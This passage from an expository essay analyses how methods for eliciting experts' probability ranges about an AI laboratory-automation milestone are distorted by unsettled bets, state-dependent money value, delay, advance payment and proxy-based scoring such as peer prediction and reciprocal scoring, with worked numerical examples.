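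But an expert may weigh the best and worst cases differently for an urn than for her own subject. She has spent years learning about laboratory automation, and knows nothing about the urn except what a stranger has told her. Suppose her range for the milestone is 20% to 60%, and her α is 0.8 for urns but 0.5 in her own field, where she gives the best and worst cases equal weight. The bet on the milestone is then worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.40 to her, and the bet against it is worth 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60.

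The urn with her true range no longer matches. Red from that urn is worth 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28 and blue is worth 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48, so she prefers to bet on her own field both times. For an urn to match, the values of red and blue must add up to 1. With an α of 0.8, they add up to 1 minus 0.6 times the width of the urn's range, so the width must be zero. The only match is an urn with exactly 40 red balls. The method therefore returns 40% with no range around it, even though her true range is 40 percentage points wide and she answered honestly and without mistakes.

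In general, the midpoint is still correct, but the method multiplies the width by

(2 × α for her field − 1) / (2 × α for urns − 1).

With an α of 0.8 for urns and a true range of 20% to 60%, the results are:

| α in her own field | Bet on the milestone | Bet against it | Range the method returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 13% to 67% |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 20% to 60% |
| 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 30% to 50% |
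| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | exactly 40% |

If her α is below one half in her own field, no urn matches, and the search again ends at a single probability. Other methods that measure α with artificial bets have the same weakness. Schmidt's correction for mixing bets would stretch a hedging zone whose width is zero, so the result would still be zero. Bose and Daripa's mechanism would measure an α of 0.8 and values of 0.40 and 0.60, which together imply exactly 40%.

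The experimenter cannot discover the problem by estimating α from the expert's matching probabilities. In the row with an α of 0.65, the two matching probabilities add up to 0.88, a shortfall of 0.12, and the method returns a width of 0.20. The earlier formula then gives ½ × (1 + 0.12/0.20) = 0.8, which is her α for urns. The formula always returns the urn α, because the error in the width cancels the difference in attitude. The median α of 0.80 that Abdellaoui and colleagues found for Paris temperatures may therefore reflect only their subjects' attitude to urns, not their attitude to the weather. More bets on the milestone for the same prize would not help either, because her choices would depend only on the same two matching probabilities.

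Nobody has measured how far experts' attitudes differ in this way, but there are signs that attitudes to ambiguity depend on the setting. Dembo and colleagues found that the best-fitting α was usually just above one half, where the urn method is least reliable, and well below the 0.80 from the Paris experiment. The two studies used different people and tasks, though, and the lower figure depends on an assumption about the range in which subjects thought the unknown chances lay. If the subjects had a narrower range in mind, a higher α would be needed to explain the same choices.

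Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli's subjects preferred bets on their own ability to equivalent random draws, which is a more direct reason to expect a difference. An expert may feel the same way about betting on her own judgement, and even a mild preference has a large effect. Suppose her true range is 20% to 60% and her α is 0.75 for both urns and events, so that the bets for and against the milestone are worth 0.30 and 0.50. If she adds 0.05 to each because she enjoys betting on a subject she knows, the method returns 30% to 50%, half the true width. If she adds 0.10 to each, it returns exactly 40%. The preference may also be one-sided, for example if she has publicly predicted that the milestone will arrive. Adding 0.05 only to the bet for the milestone gives 27.5% to 57.5%, which is narrower than her true range and centred higher.

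As with matching probabilities, the experimenter can still compare one expert's ranges for different questions in her field, because a constant α above one half stretches or shrinks them all by the same factor. Comparisons between experts are much less reliable, since the expert who feels most familiar with the subject may appear the most precise only because she likes betting on it.

A better solution might be to fill the urn with cases from the expert's own field. The experimenter could collect 100 past automation projects, tell her that at least 20 met their deadlines and at least 40 missed them, and pay her according to one project drawn at random. Her attitude to this bet should be closer to her attitude to a bet on the milestone. But she may know something about the other 40 projects, in which case her range for the urn would differ from the one the experimenter announced.

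## When the event may never be settled or the prize may lose its value

The students who tested the urn method learned the results of their bets the same day and could spend any winnings, paid in euros, that evening. With a bet on whether AI systems will run a laboratory unaided by 2035, people may never agree on the result, and $100 may be worth much more or much less to the expert by then, depending on what has happened. Even if the expert maximises expected utility and makes no mistakes, the possibility that the bet is never settled can make a precise probability look like a range, and uncertainty about the prize's value can make a wide range look narrow.

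### An unsettled bet looks like an ambiguous one

Suppose an expert has a single probability of 60% for the milestone and thinks the bets have an 80% chance of being settled, whether or not the milestone occurs. An unsettled bet pays nothing, so she sees a 48% chance (0.8 × 60%) of winning a bet on the milestone and a 32% chance (0.8 × 40%) of winning a bet against it. The lotteries are settled regardless, so these are her matching probabilities. They add up to 80%, and the 20-point shortfall from 100% looks just like ambiguity aversion.

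The urn method then turns the missing points into a range. Let her α be 0.8 for urns. The midpoint of the matching urn is (1 + 0.48 − 0.32)/2 = 58%, and its width is the shortfall of 0.20 divided by 2α − 1 = 0.6, or about 33 points. The method therefore reports a range of about 41% to 75% for someone whose probability is exactly 60%. The lower the chance of settlement, the wider the false range:

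| Chance of settlement | Value of the bet on the milestone | Value of the bet against it | Range the urn method returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.40 | exactly 60% |
| 90% | 0.54 | 0.36 | 51% to 67% |
| 80% | 0.48 | 0.32 | 41% to 75% |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.24 | 23% to 89% |
| 40% | 0.24 | 0.16 | no urn matches |

Mixing bets can go wrong in the same way. In the pairwise version, the full hedge can pay even if the event is never settled, so the expert prefers it at every threshold from 48% to 68%. An experimenter who assumes she is a maxmin expert would report that interval as her range.

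An experimenter can check for this by adding a third bet, which pays if the question is settled by a given date, whichever way the answer goes. Our expert values it at 80%, the sum of her other two bets, so the chance of no settlement explains the whole shortfall. An expert with a range of 20% to 60%, an α of 0.75 and the same 80% chance of settlement would value the bets for and against the milestone at 24% and 40%. These add up to 64%, which is 16 points below the value of the third bet, and that gap comes from her imprecision. The check separates the two effects cleanly only if the expert has a precise opinion about the chance of settlement.

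### Calling off the bets

A better solution is to make the urn or lottery depend on settlement too, as in the version of Karni's mechanism that cancels both options if the event is never settled. Bruno de Finetti used such *called-off bets* to define conditional probability. If settlement is equally likely whatever the outcome, the chance of settlement affects both options equally, so the false range disappears.

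This weakens incentives and also delays payment. A bet on an urn could have paid out on the day of the interview, but now it cannot pay out until 2035, like the other bets.

The called-off bet measures the probability of the milestone *given* that the bet is settled. This equals the ordinary probability only if settlement is equally likely whether or not the milestone occurs. A success might be harder to establish than a failure, for example because a company keeps its automated laboratory secret or critics dispute that it runs unaided. Suppose that settlement has a 50% chance if the milestone occurs and is certain if it does not. An expert who gives the milestone a probability of 60% then gives a settled success a chance of 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% and a settled failure a chance of 40%, so her answer is 0.30/0.70, or about 43%. If the two settlement chances were reversed, she would answer 75%.

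In terms of odds, the rule is simple:

odds given settlement = true odds × (chance of settlement if the event occurs / chance of settlement if it does not).

Here the true odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Multiplying them by one half gives odds of 0.75, or a probability of 43%. An experimenter who knows the ratio can undo the distortion. If he knows only that the ratio is between one half and one, an answer of 43% could come from any true probability between 43% and 60%.

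He could avoid called-off bets by announcing that an unsettled question counts as a failure. But he would then be asking about a different event, a *confirmed* success, which the same expert gives a 30% chance.

For experts with a probability range, the called-off version of the urn method is guaranteed to be exact only if every prior gives settlement the same chance c. Then c multiplies the best and worst cases of every bet equally and cancels. If the chance differs between priors, the worst case for a bet may combine a low chance of winning with a low chance of settlement, and this combination can differ between the event and the urn.

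Suppose an expert with an α of 0.75 is torn between two views, and her set of priors consists of these views and all mixtures of them:

| | Chance of the milestone | Chance of settlement | Settled success | Settled failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow view | 20% | 40% | 8% | 32% |
| Fast view | 60% | 80% | 48% | 32% |

Within each view, settlement is equally likely whatever the outcome, so her range given settlement is still 20% to 60%. The called-off bet on the milestone is worth 0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.48 = 0.18 to her. The bet against it has a 32% chance of winning on both views, so it is worth 0.32 and does not seem ambiguous. The urn that matches both values has exactly 36 red balls, which makes red worth 0.36 × (0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8) = 0.18 and blue worth 0.32. The repair has therefore reduced her range to a single number, 36%, which is below the range's midpoint of 40%.

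The harm comes from the link between the expert's opinions about settlement and about the milestone. If she thought that any chance of settlement from 40% to 80% could go with any probability of the milestone from 20% to 60%, an urn with her own range would still match. The link does no harm under the unanimity rule, because she compares the called-off bet and the lottery one prior at a time, and the chance of settlement cancels within each prior. Her undecided region is then exactly her range given settlement.

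### Money that is worth more in one outcome

Even if everyone can settle a question, the prize may be worth little by then. *How can I bet on short timelines* describes this problem from the point of view of someone who gives a 50% chance to a "point of no return" by 2030, after which money has no value to him. A bet that pays after that point is worth about nothing to him, whatever the odds.

Others may find that money is worth more after the event, or just somewhat less. Let v₁ be the value to the expert of the prize if the milestone occurs and v₀ its value if it does not. A bet on the milestone is worth p × v₁. A lottery that pays in 2035 with a known chance m is worth m × [p × v₁ + (1 − p) × v₀], because she may win it in either kind of world. Setting the two equal gives

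m/(1 − m) = p/(1 − p) × v₁/v₀.

Her reported odds are her true odds multiplied by the ratio of the two values. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) derives the same formula for scoring rules that pay in chances of winning a fixed prize. These rules keep risk attitudes from distorting reports, but they don't prevent this distortion, which comes from the value of the prize itself.

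An expert who follows the unanimity rule applies the formula to each of her priors. If her range is 20% to 60%, the odds at its ends are 0.25 and 1.5. If money is worth a tenth as much when the milestone occurs, these fall to 0.025 and 0.15, and the range becomes about 2% to 13%:

| Value of money if the milestone occurs, relative to its value if not | Range she appears to have |
|---|---|
| ten times as much | 71% to 94% |
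| the same | 20% to 60% |
| half as much | 11% to 43% |
| a tenth | 2% to 13% |
| nothing | exactly 0% |

The width shrinks from 40 points to 11, although her beliefs have not changed. An experimenter who saw only her answers would think she was confident that the event was unlikely. The urn method has the same problem, since an expert with the same range and an α of 0.75 would match an urn with a range of about 0% to 14%, assuming that the urn also pays in 2035.

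Uncertainty about the value of money can also make an expert with a single probability appear to have a range. Suppose she gives the milestone a 60% chance but doesn't know whether money will be worth as much after it as it would be otherwise, or only a tenth as much. If she prefers an option only when it is better at every value she considers possible, she cannot rank a bet on the milestone against lotteries with a 13% to 60% chance of winning.

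An expert who cares about the outcome, whether she dreads the milestone or has worked for it all her life, may still answer honestly if an extra $100 would be worth the same to her either way. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) gives an example where the value of money does depend on the outcome. A woman's husband has been paralysed by an illness, and she would enjoy extra money much more if he recovered. Suppose she is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money were equally valuable to her in both cases, her indifference would mean she gave him a 90% chance of recovery. But it fits a 10% chance just as well if a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he is healthy.

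Further bets on his recovery cannot distinguish between these explanations. Any set of choices between bets is also consistent with different probabilities, if the value of money in each outcome is rescaled to compensate. The standard theory gets a unique probability only by assuming that money has the same value in every outcome. The mathematician Robert Aumann raised this objection with Savage, who replied that it was serious but "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along." As Tsakas points out, Karni's mechanism, scoring rules and matching probabilities all have the same problem, because each report is a choice from a menu of bets.

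### Stakes the expert already has

The value of money often depends on the event because the expert already has a stake in it. Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler analysed this problem in 1988, and their work reappears as *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* in a book by Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999). They compare lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes (which pay a fixed sum if the event occurs). If utility is proportional to money, all three give the expert's true probability even when she has other stakes in the event. If utility is not proportional to money and she has no other stakes, lotteries still work, but the other two methods become accurate only as the payments approach zero. If she does have other stakes, all three can give the wrong probability.

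An expert on laboratory automation may well own shares in a company that sells it. Suppose she will have $400,000 if the milestone occurs and $100,000 if it does not, and that her utility is the logarithm of her wealth. An extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to her after a success as after a failure. If her range is 20% to 60% and she honestly follows the unanimity rule, she will appear to have a range of 6% to 27%. A bet against the milestone insures her shares, so she values it more than her beliefs alone would justify.

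A laboratory technician who expects to lose half her wealth if machines take over her work has the opposite problem. With the same utility function, a dollar is worth twice as much to her if the milestone occurs, so the same range looks like 33% to 75%. In a study of both women, the technician would appear to think the milestone more likely than the shareholder does, although they hold the same probability range.

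Making the prize smaller does not help, because the ratio of the first extra dollar's value in one outcome to its value in the other stays the same. Jaffray and Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable*, propose two ways to handle stakes that the experimenter cannot see. The first assumes that the utility of money has a limit, and uses payments so large that what the expert already owns hardly matters. In the second, the experimenter infers the expert's existing stakes from her choices before eliciting any probabilities, and then corrects for them.

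Tsakas finds neither very practical. The first requires enormous or imaginary prizes, and the second needs a lot of data and covers only monetary stakes. Asking experts to list their shareholdings is easier and shows the direction of the distortion. The experimenter would also have to know how the expert's utility changes with wealth to work out the size of the distortion.

### Detecting and removing the distortion

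Tsakas shows that one extra choice can reveal the direction. The experimenter needs some action that makes the event slightly more likely, such as a small grant to a robotics group. The expert chooses between two coin tosses:

- heads, she gets the prize and the group gets the grant; tails, neither gets anything
- heads, she gets the prize; tails, the group gets the grant

The grant has a 50% chance either way, so her choice cannot affect the milestone. She decides only whether the prize comes with the grant or without it. Suppose the grant raises her probability from 60% to 62%, and the prize is worth $100 to her if the milestone is not reached and $10 if it is. The first toss gives her a prize worth 0.62 × $10 + 0.38 × $100 = $44.20, and the second gives her one worth $46.00, each half the time. She chooses the second, which shows that money is worth less to her after a success and that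 her reported probability is too low. Someone whose report is too high chooses the first, and someone who is indifferent has reported correctly.

The experimenter need not know how much the grant helps. The test also works under the unanimity rule if the grant helps under every one of the expert's priors, because the same toss is then better under all of them. But the difference here is only 90 cents, and the experimenter cannot infer the size of the distortion from the choice. An expert may also choose a toss because of her own views about who deserves grants.

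The newer method in *Belief identification by proxy* identifies the probability itself. It uses a side question that is related to the event but does not matter to the expert once she knows how the event turned out. In the example of the paralysed husband, he takes part in a trial that gives him either a drug or a placebo, each with a 50% chance. His wife does not mind which he got, once she knows whether he has recovered. The experimenter can therefore offer her one set of bets on the drug that count only if he recovers, and another that count only if he does not. Within each set, money is worth the same to her whether he got the drug or the placebo.

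Suppose her answers are that he got the drug with a chance of 80% if he recovers and 40% if he does not. Let x be her overall probability that he recovers. The chance of his getting the drug is known to be 50%, so 0.8x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.5, which gives x = 25%. The rest follows:

| | He recovers | He stays paralysed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| placebo | 5% | 45% | 50% |

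The placebo doesn't change his chances, so her original probability of recovery is 5/50 = 10%. The insurance choice alone had suggested 90%.

Trials like this are rarely available, but Tsakas explains how to build a substitute. The experimenter collects predictions from several advisers and puts a green ball in an urn for each "yes" and a red ball for each "no". He then adds meaningless balls, half of them green and half red. After drawing a ball, he tells the expert its colour and what share of the balls of that colour are real predictions. The side question is whether the drawn ball is a real prediction or a meaningless one. The expert can think the advisers are good or bad, as long as she does not think they are useless.

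The method assumes a single probability, and small ranges in the answers can produce a large range in the result. If the wife's two answers were 75% to 85% and 35% to 45%, her probability of recovery could be anything from about 4% to 19%, depending on which values go together. The method also works only if money keeps some value in both outcomes. If the expert thinks that money will be worthless after the event, she has no reason to think carefully about bets that count only if it occurs. The bets also cannot pay until someone has settled both the main question and the side question.

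### Delay

Waiting reduces the value of a prize even if nothing dramatic happens. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes his bet with Karnofsky about whether AI will transform the world economy. Karnofsky could win $5,000, depending on events up to the end of 2044. At an interest rate of 5% a year, $5,000 paid then is worth about $2,100 at the end of 2026.

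If the experimenter pays urn bets today and event bets in 2035, the delay has the same effect as a chance of non-settlement. Someone who discounts the future by 5% a year values a prize nine years away at 64% of the same prize today. If she gives the event a single probability of 60% and her α for urns is 0.8, she would match the event to an urn with a range of about 27% to 86%. Paying every bet on the same date removes this error, because the discount then applies to both urn and event bets.

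The prize has to be paid on a fixed date, not on the day the answer becomes known. Suppose the experimenter pays everyone as soon as the milestone occurs, or at the end of 2035 if it does not. If the expert thinks a success would come around 2030, a prize for betting on success would arrive five years earlier than a prize for betting against it. At a discount rate of 5% a year, that makes it worth 1.28 times as much, so a true probability of 40% looks like 46%.

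Even with fixed dates, the experimenter may have left his job, lost his funding or forgotten the bet by 2035. If the expert doubts that he will pay, this affects her choices in the same way as doubt that the event will be settled. The doubt cancels out if the urn bets carry the same risk of non-payment, but otherwise it creates a false range.

### Payment in advance

An expert who expects money to be worthless after the event will not care about winning it then, but she may still want money now. In January 2017, Caplan (2017) announced a bet on this basis with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. Caplan paid him $100 at once. Yudkowsky will owe $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the terms, the world has not ended if there are still biological humans on the surface of the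 Earth. Yudkowsky can therefore use the money before the disaster he fears, and he owes Caplan only if the world survives, which is the only case in which Caplan could collect.

These terms don't reveal most people's probabilities, because most people can get $100 today by borrowing or by spending their savings, and they will not have to repay a bank after the end of the world either. Someone who has no other way to get $100 today, and who values money equally at both dates, should accept only if he gives the end of the world a chance of at least 50%.

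The general case shows how much this matters. Suppose an expert can borrow $100 from a bank and repay $120 in 2035 whatever happens, or take $100 from the experimenter and repay a sum R only if the milestone has not occurred. With the same symbols as before, the two are equally good for her when

R/120 = 1 + p/(1 − p) × v₁/v₀.

The term added to 1 is the same distorted odds that she would report in an ordinary bet. If she follows the unanimity rule and has a range of 20% to 60%, these are the sums between which she cannot decide:

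| Value of money if the milestone occurs, relative to its value if not | Repayments she cannot rank against the loan |
|---|---|
| the same | $150 to $300 |
| a tenth | $123 to $138 |
| nothing | none: she takes the bet below $120 and the loan above it |

Paying the pessimist in advance gives her something worth having, but it does not make her beliefs easier to measure. In the last row, she behaves the same way whether she thinks the event is almost certain or almost impossible.

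The same is true of the person who pays. If the world ends, Caplan will lose whatever he would have earned by investing the $100 elsewhere, so the chance of its ending reduces the value of both options equally. He sees the bet mainly as one on real interest rates staying below 5.5% a year, the rate at which $100 would double by 2030 anyway. In the comments on Caplan's announcement, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan. Yudkowsky wrote that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong belief. He had lost two large bets the year before and wanted to exploit Caplan's record of never losing one.

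Later bets offer steeper terms. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a bet in which Caplan paid Greg Colbourn $250, and Colbourn must pay back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. Repaying double in under four years amounts to a real interest rate of at least 19% a year, far more than an ordinary loan costs. A borrower with good credit would have no financial reason to accept, however pessimistic he was.

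Colbourn had already made a similar bet, and the discussion of it shows other reasons for accepting one. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) reports that Vasco Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. In return, Colbourn promised to transfer €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028 if he or any of his heirs were still alive. Colbourn explained that he could not get a bank loan without a stable income and would have to pay about 10% interest on loans backed by cryptocurrency. His main motive was to show publicly that he took the danger seriously. He also thought that a given sum would do PauseAI more good now than twice as much would in 2028. Someone who believes that should take the bet even if they are certain they will have to repay.

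Grilo calculated that he needed a 60% chance that Colbourn would pay, because the bet would double his money and he could expect his investments to grow by 20% over the same period. Strictly, this is the chance of payment if the world survives, since his investments would be lost too if it didn't. He judged the chance high enough from what he knew of Colbourn. Collateral would be safer for the lender, but a borrower who sets aside enough money to guarantee repayment can't spend it before the end, and the point of paying him in advance was to let him do so.

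Financial markets offer a version of the bet without a personal lender. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that people who expect transformative AI sooner than market prices imply can borrow cheaply now or bet that real interest rates will rise. Someone who bets on rates can collect before AI arrives if rates rise early enough. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a reply whose title refers to the efficient-market hypothesis, argues that they probably won't, because rates would rise in time only if very many people started saving less. An investor who is sure about AI could therefore still lose by misjudging what ordinary savers expect.

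## Paying on other people's answers or a later verdict

Nobody can settle the laboratory milestone before 2035, but an experimenter can find out next month what other experts say about it. She could pay an expert according to those answers, or according to the verdict of a panel that studies the question. If either proxy arrives soon, she can also pay while money still has its usual value. Lehmann (2025) reviews more than 25 such mechanisms in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*. Each needs some link between the proxy and the truth, because payments unrelated to the event can't reward honesty about it. Most rely on people basing their answers on evidence about the same thing.

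What an expert reads affects what she expects her colleagues to say. Suppose every expert on a large panel starts with a 50% probability for the milestone and then reads a different study. Each study has an 80% chance of being encouraging if the milestone will occur and a 20% chance if it will not. An expert who reads an encouraging study raises her probability to 80% and expects 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68% of her colleagues to have read encouraging studies too. An expert who reads a discouraging study lowers her probability to 20% and expects 32% of her colleagues to have read encouraging ones.

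### Scoring answers against answers

*Peer prediction*, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) proposed in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, asks each expert only whether her study was encouraging. The experimenter converts the answer into a forecast of what a randomly chosen colleague will report, 68% or 32%, and applies a proper scoring rule to it. If the payment is $100 × (1 − Brier penalty) and her colleagues are honest, an expert expects $78.24 for the truth and $65.28 for a lie. Honesty is thus an *equilibrium*, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to depart from it. But there are others:

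| What everyone on the panel reports | Average payment |
|---|---|
| what she read | $78.24 |
| the opposite of what she read | $78.24 |
| "encouraging", whatever she read | $89.76 |

The answers in the last row contain no information, yet they pay best. The experimenter must also know the shared prior and the reliability of the studies to calculate the 68% and 32%.

The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, avoids this problem by asking a second question. Each expert gives her own answer and predicts how many others will give it. An answer's score is the logarithm of its actual share divided by the geometric average of the predicted shares, so answers that are more common than people predicted earn money. Suppose 80% of the panel say "encouraging" and the average prediction for that answer is 58.5%. It scores ln(0.80/0.585) = 0.31. "Discouraging", with a 20% share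 and an average prediction of 37%, scores −0.62. At $10 a point, the majority gain about $3 each and the minority lose about $6 each. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

This works because, under a shared prior, people who hold an opinion give higher estimates of how common it is than people who don't, so even an expert in the minority has a reason to be honest. The method needs a large panel and categorical answers. *Eliciting health beliefs* points out that having to predict everyone else's answers also makes the task harder and less transparent. The method doesn't rule out false agreement either, since according to Lehmann it has dishonest equilibria that pay at least as much as honesty. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that an experimenter who doesn't know the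 prior can never make honesty pay strictly more than everyone consistently swapping the labels.

The Bayesian truth serum's assumption of a shared prior is unusually easy to check, because an expert's answer and her prediction of other people's answers together imply her prior. Lehmann found no study that reported checking it, and data from related studies suggest that people's priors often differ a good deal.

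*Bayesian markets* replace the logarithms with a simple trade. In *Bayesian markets to elicit private information*, Baillon (2017) offers people an asset whose value in dollars is the share of "yes" answers. Suppose the price is 50 cents and buying counts as answering yes. An expert with an encouraging study expects the asset to be worth 68 cents, so she buys it and expects to gain 18 cents. An expert with a discouraging study expects it to be worth 32 cents, so she sells and also expects to gain 18 cents, at the organiser's expense. The method works only if the price lies between 32 and 68 cents and the experts share a prior. Someone who thinks her colleagues are all optimists will buy even after a discouraging study. In the simple version that Lehmann describes, if everyone on a panel buys regardless of their evidence, the asset is worth a dollar and each member earns 50 cents.

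Baillon and Xu avoid the need for a shared prior by having people bet on comparisons. For example, a call centre customer bets on whether the employee who served her has a higher or lower satisfaction rate than another employee picked at random. This resembles a menu of bets paid on a proxy, but each bet reveals only a yes-or-no answer.

### Forecasting the other forecasters

In *reciprocal scoring*, experts give a number instead. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters with good records into two groups and pay each person according to how close she comes to the other group's median. Suppose the payment is $100 × (1 − squared distance). An expert who believes 60% but expects the other group's median to be 30% expects to earn $9 less by reporting 60% than by reporting 30%. She has a reason to be honest only if she expects the other group to agree with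 her.

Karger and colleagues expect this of good forecasters, even when one finds something unusual. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But whoever finds it must also persuade enough teammates to move the median.

They illustrate the danger of false agreement with three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same forecast for deaths from pandemics over the next century. The three could agree on zero without doing any work, on 100 million after a quick search, or on 500 million after careful modelling. If everyone knows that at least one of them always works hard, only the careful answer remains an equilibrium. This argument assumes that everyone who works hard arrives at the same answer, which is least likely when the evidence supports a wide range.

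*Self-resolving prediction markets* use a better-informed forecaster as the proxy. In the design of Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, experts arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed chance, and the last forecast takes the place of the truth. An expert who moves the forecast from p to q, when the last one is r, receives

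r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

At $100 per scoring point, an expert who moves the forecast from 40% to 60% earns about $16 if the last forecast is 70% and loses about $16 if it is 30%.

An expert might be tempted to exaggerate to influence the last forecast. To prevent this, the final few experts receive a flat fee, so several people follow everyone who is paid by the formula, and their evidence dilutes her influence. Srinivasan and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between her own probability and what she expects the last forecast to be. With studies as reliable as those in the example, the gap is at most about 10 points if ten more experts follow her, and about 1 point if twenty do.

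The proof assumes that experts share a prior and that their evidence is independent given the outcome. Experts on AI mostly read the same papers, so twenty of them may have far fewer than twenty independent pieces of evidence. In *Tell Me Why*, Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025) address this overlap by paying experts to explain their forecasts, so that later experts can avoid counting the same evidence twice.

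A market pays nothing when everyone repeats the same forecast, because nobody improves on the previous one. That makes lazy agreement less attractive than under peer prediction, though the panel could still swap the labels. An honest panel can also agree on something false if its shared prior is badly wrong, and no payment based on the panel's own answers will correct that.

### A judge for a few of the questions

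In *sampled adjudication*, the experimenter collects forecasts on many questions, picks a few at random and hires a judge to research them. The method doesn't require the experts to agree about anything. Because they don't know which questions will be judged, they have a reason to be careful with all of them. Judging only a few weakens the incentive, just as a small chance of settlement does, and a larger prize can again make up for it. But experts may try to predict the judge's verdict rather than the outcome itself.

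One forecasting experiment tried this with a researcher known for checking the claims in popular books. She chose ten claims from a history of European industrialisation, plus one about the book's overall reliability, and spent three minutes on a first estimate of each. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes' work on each claim. She researched eight of the ten, chosen at random, in a total of six hours.

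The combined predictions of the 19 forecasters recruited through people interested in forecasting had an average logarithmic score of about −0.5, roughly what someone gets for being 70% confident in the right answer to a yes-or-no question. Paid online workers and the researcher's own first estimates both scored about −4, as if they had given a 5% chance to something that happened. The online workers had less time and did not know who the judge was. The organisers estimated that getting the 19 forecasters' predictions cost about 20% more than asking the researcher, but most of the predictions' value came from the first two on each claim.

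The researcher read the forecasters' sources and arguments before she decided, although the organisers had removed their opinions, so the forecasters may have influenced the verdicts they were trying to predict. The experiment shows that interested outsiders can anticipate a careful researcher's verdicts, which is useful to anyone who trusts her, but it didn't test whether she was right about the industrial revolution.

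### From the proxy's range to the event's

These mechanisms elicit a category or a single number rather than a range, and their proofs assume that each expert has a single prior. An experimenter could adapt reciprocal scoring by asking each expert to predict the median lower and upper probabilities that the other group will report. The impossibility theorem for scores doesn't rule this out, because other people's reports are numbers that anyone can observe. But an expert who is certain that the probability is 40% would still report 20% to 60% if she expected the others to do so. Both groups could also earn the full prize by always reporting 0% to 100%.

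A bet menu is more promising because the urn method works for any event that somebody will observe. The experimenter can therefore replace "the milestone occurs by 2035" with "a panel rules in 2036 that it occurred". Under the same conditions as before, she gets the expert's true probability range for the ruling. If the panel must say yes or no by a fixed date, she doesn't need called-off bets.

How far this lies from the range for the milestone depends on how often the panel might be wrong. Under any single prior,

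P(milestone) = P(panel says yes) − P(panel says yes wrongly) + P(panel says no wrongly).

Let ε be the highest chance that any of the expert's priors gives to the ruling being wrong. The two probabilities then differ by at most ε under every prior, so the lowest and the highest also move by at most ε, and the width of the range changes by at most 2ε. For an expert whose range for the ruling is 20% to 60%, the bounds are:

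| Highest chance of a wrong ruling (ε) | Lower probability of the milestone | Upper probability of the milestone | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| 5% | 15% to 25% | 55% to 65% | 30 to 50 points |
| 10% | 10% to 30% | 50% to 70% | 20 to 60 points |
| 20% | 0% to 40% | 40% to 80% | 0 to 80 points |

An expert can even be precise about the ruling and imprecise about the milestone. She may be sure that the panel has a 40% chance of saying yes, but not know whether it is too credulous or too strict. If ε is 10%, her range for the milestone could be 30% to 50%, and her choices from the menu would reveal none of that imprecision.

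Random errors by the panel also make experts look more precise than they are. Suppose everyone agrees that the panel has a 70% chance of being right, whether or not the milestone occurs. An expert whose range for the milestone is 20% to 60% then has a range of only 38% to 54% for the panel ruling that it occurred. The experimenter can recover the original range if the 70% is reliable. But the calculation depends on how accurate the expert believes the panel is, and if nobody ever learns whether the panel was right, the experimenter can only ask her.

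The bound is of little use when the proxy is another expert's forecast. The experimenter can turn a colleague's 40% forecast into a bet that pays out with a 40% chance, but even if 40% is the best possible forecast, an independent draw at those odds will differ from the event 48% of the time. Srinivasan et al. give a better argument. If the colleague starts from the same prior as the expert and knows everything she knows and more, her expectation of his forecast equals her own probability. The bet is then worth as much to her as a bet on the event.

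An expert with a set of priors can share only one of them with this colleague, however. Let her range be 20% to 60%, and suppose the colleague starts from 40% and then reads some independent studies of the kind described above. Her range for a bet paid on his forecast is:

| Studies the colleague reads | Range for the bet on his forecast |
|---|---|
| none | exactly 40% |
| 1 | 33% to 47% |
| 5 | 24% to 56% |
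| very many | close to 20% to 60% |

With no new evidence, she knows exactly what he will say, so the bet doesn't reflect her own imprecision about the milestone. It starts to reflect that imprecision only as the evidence comes close to revealing the truth. A ruling made after 2035 can rest on evidence that strong, but a forecast made today usually can't. Menus that pay out on today's forecasts are therefore likely to make experts look too precise, even if they answer honestly.

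### How the methods did when the answers came in

The best evidence for paying on a proxy is an experiment in which Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities several weeks ahead, such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group could win $100 for accuracy, and another could win it for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. A third group had no incentive to be accurate.

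| What could win the prize | Median error of best guesses | Median error of full distributions |
|---|---|---|
| accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
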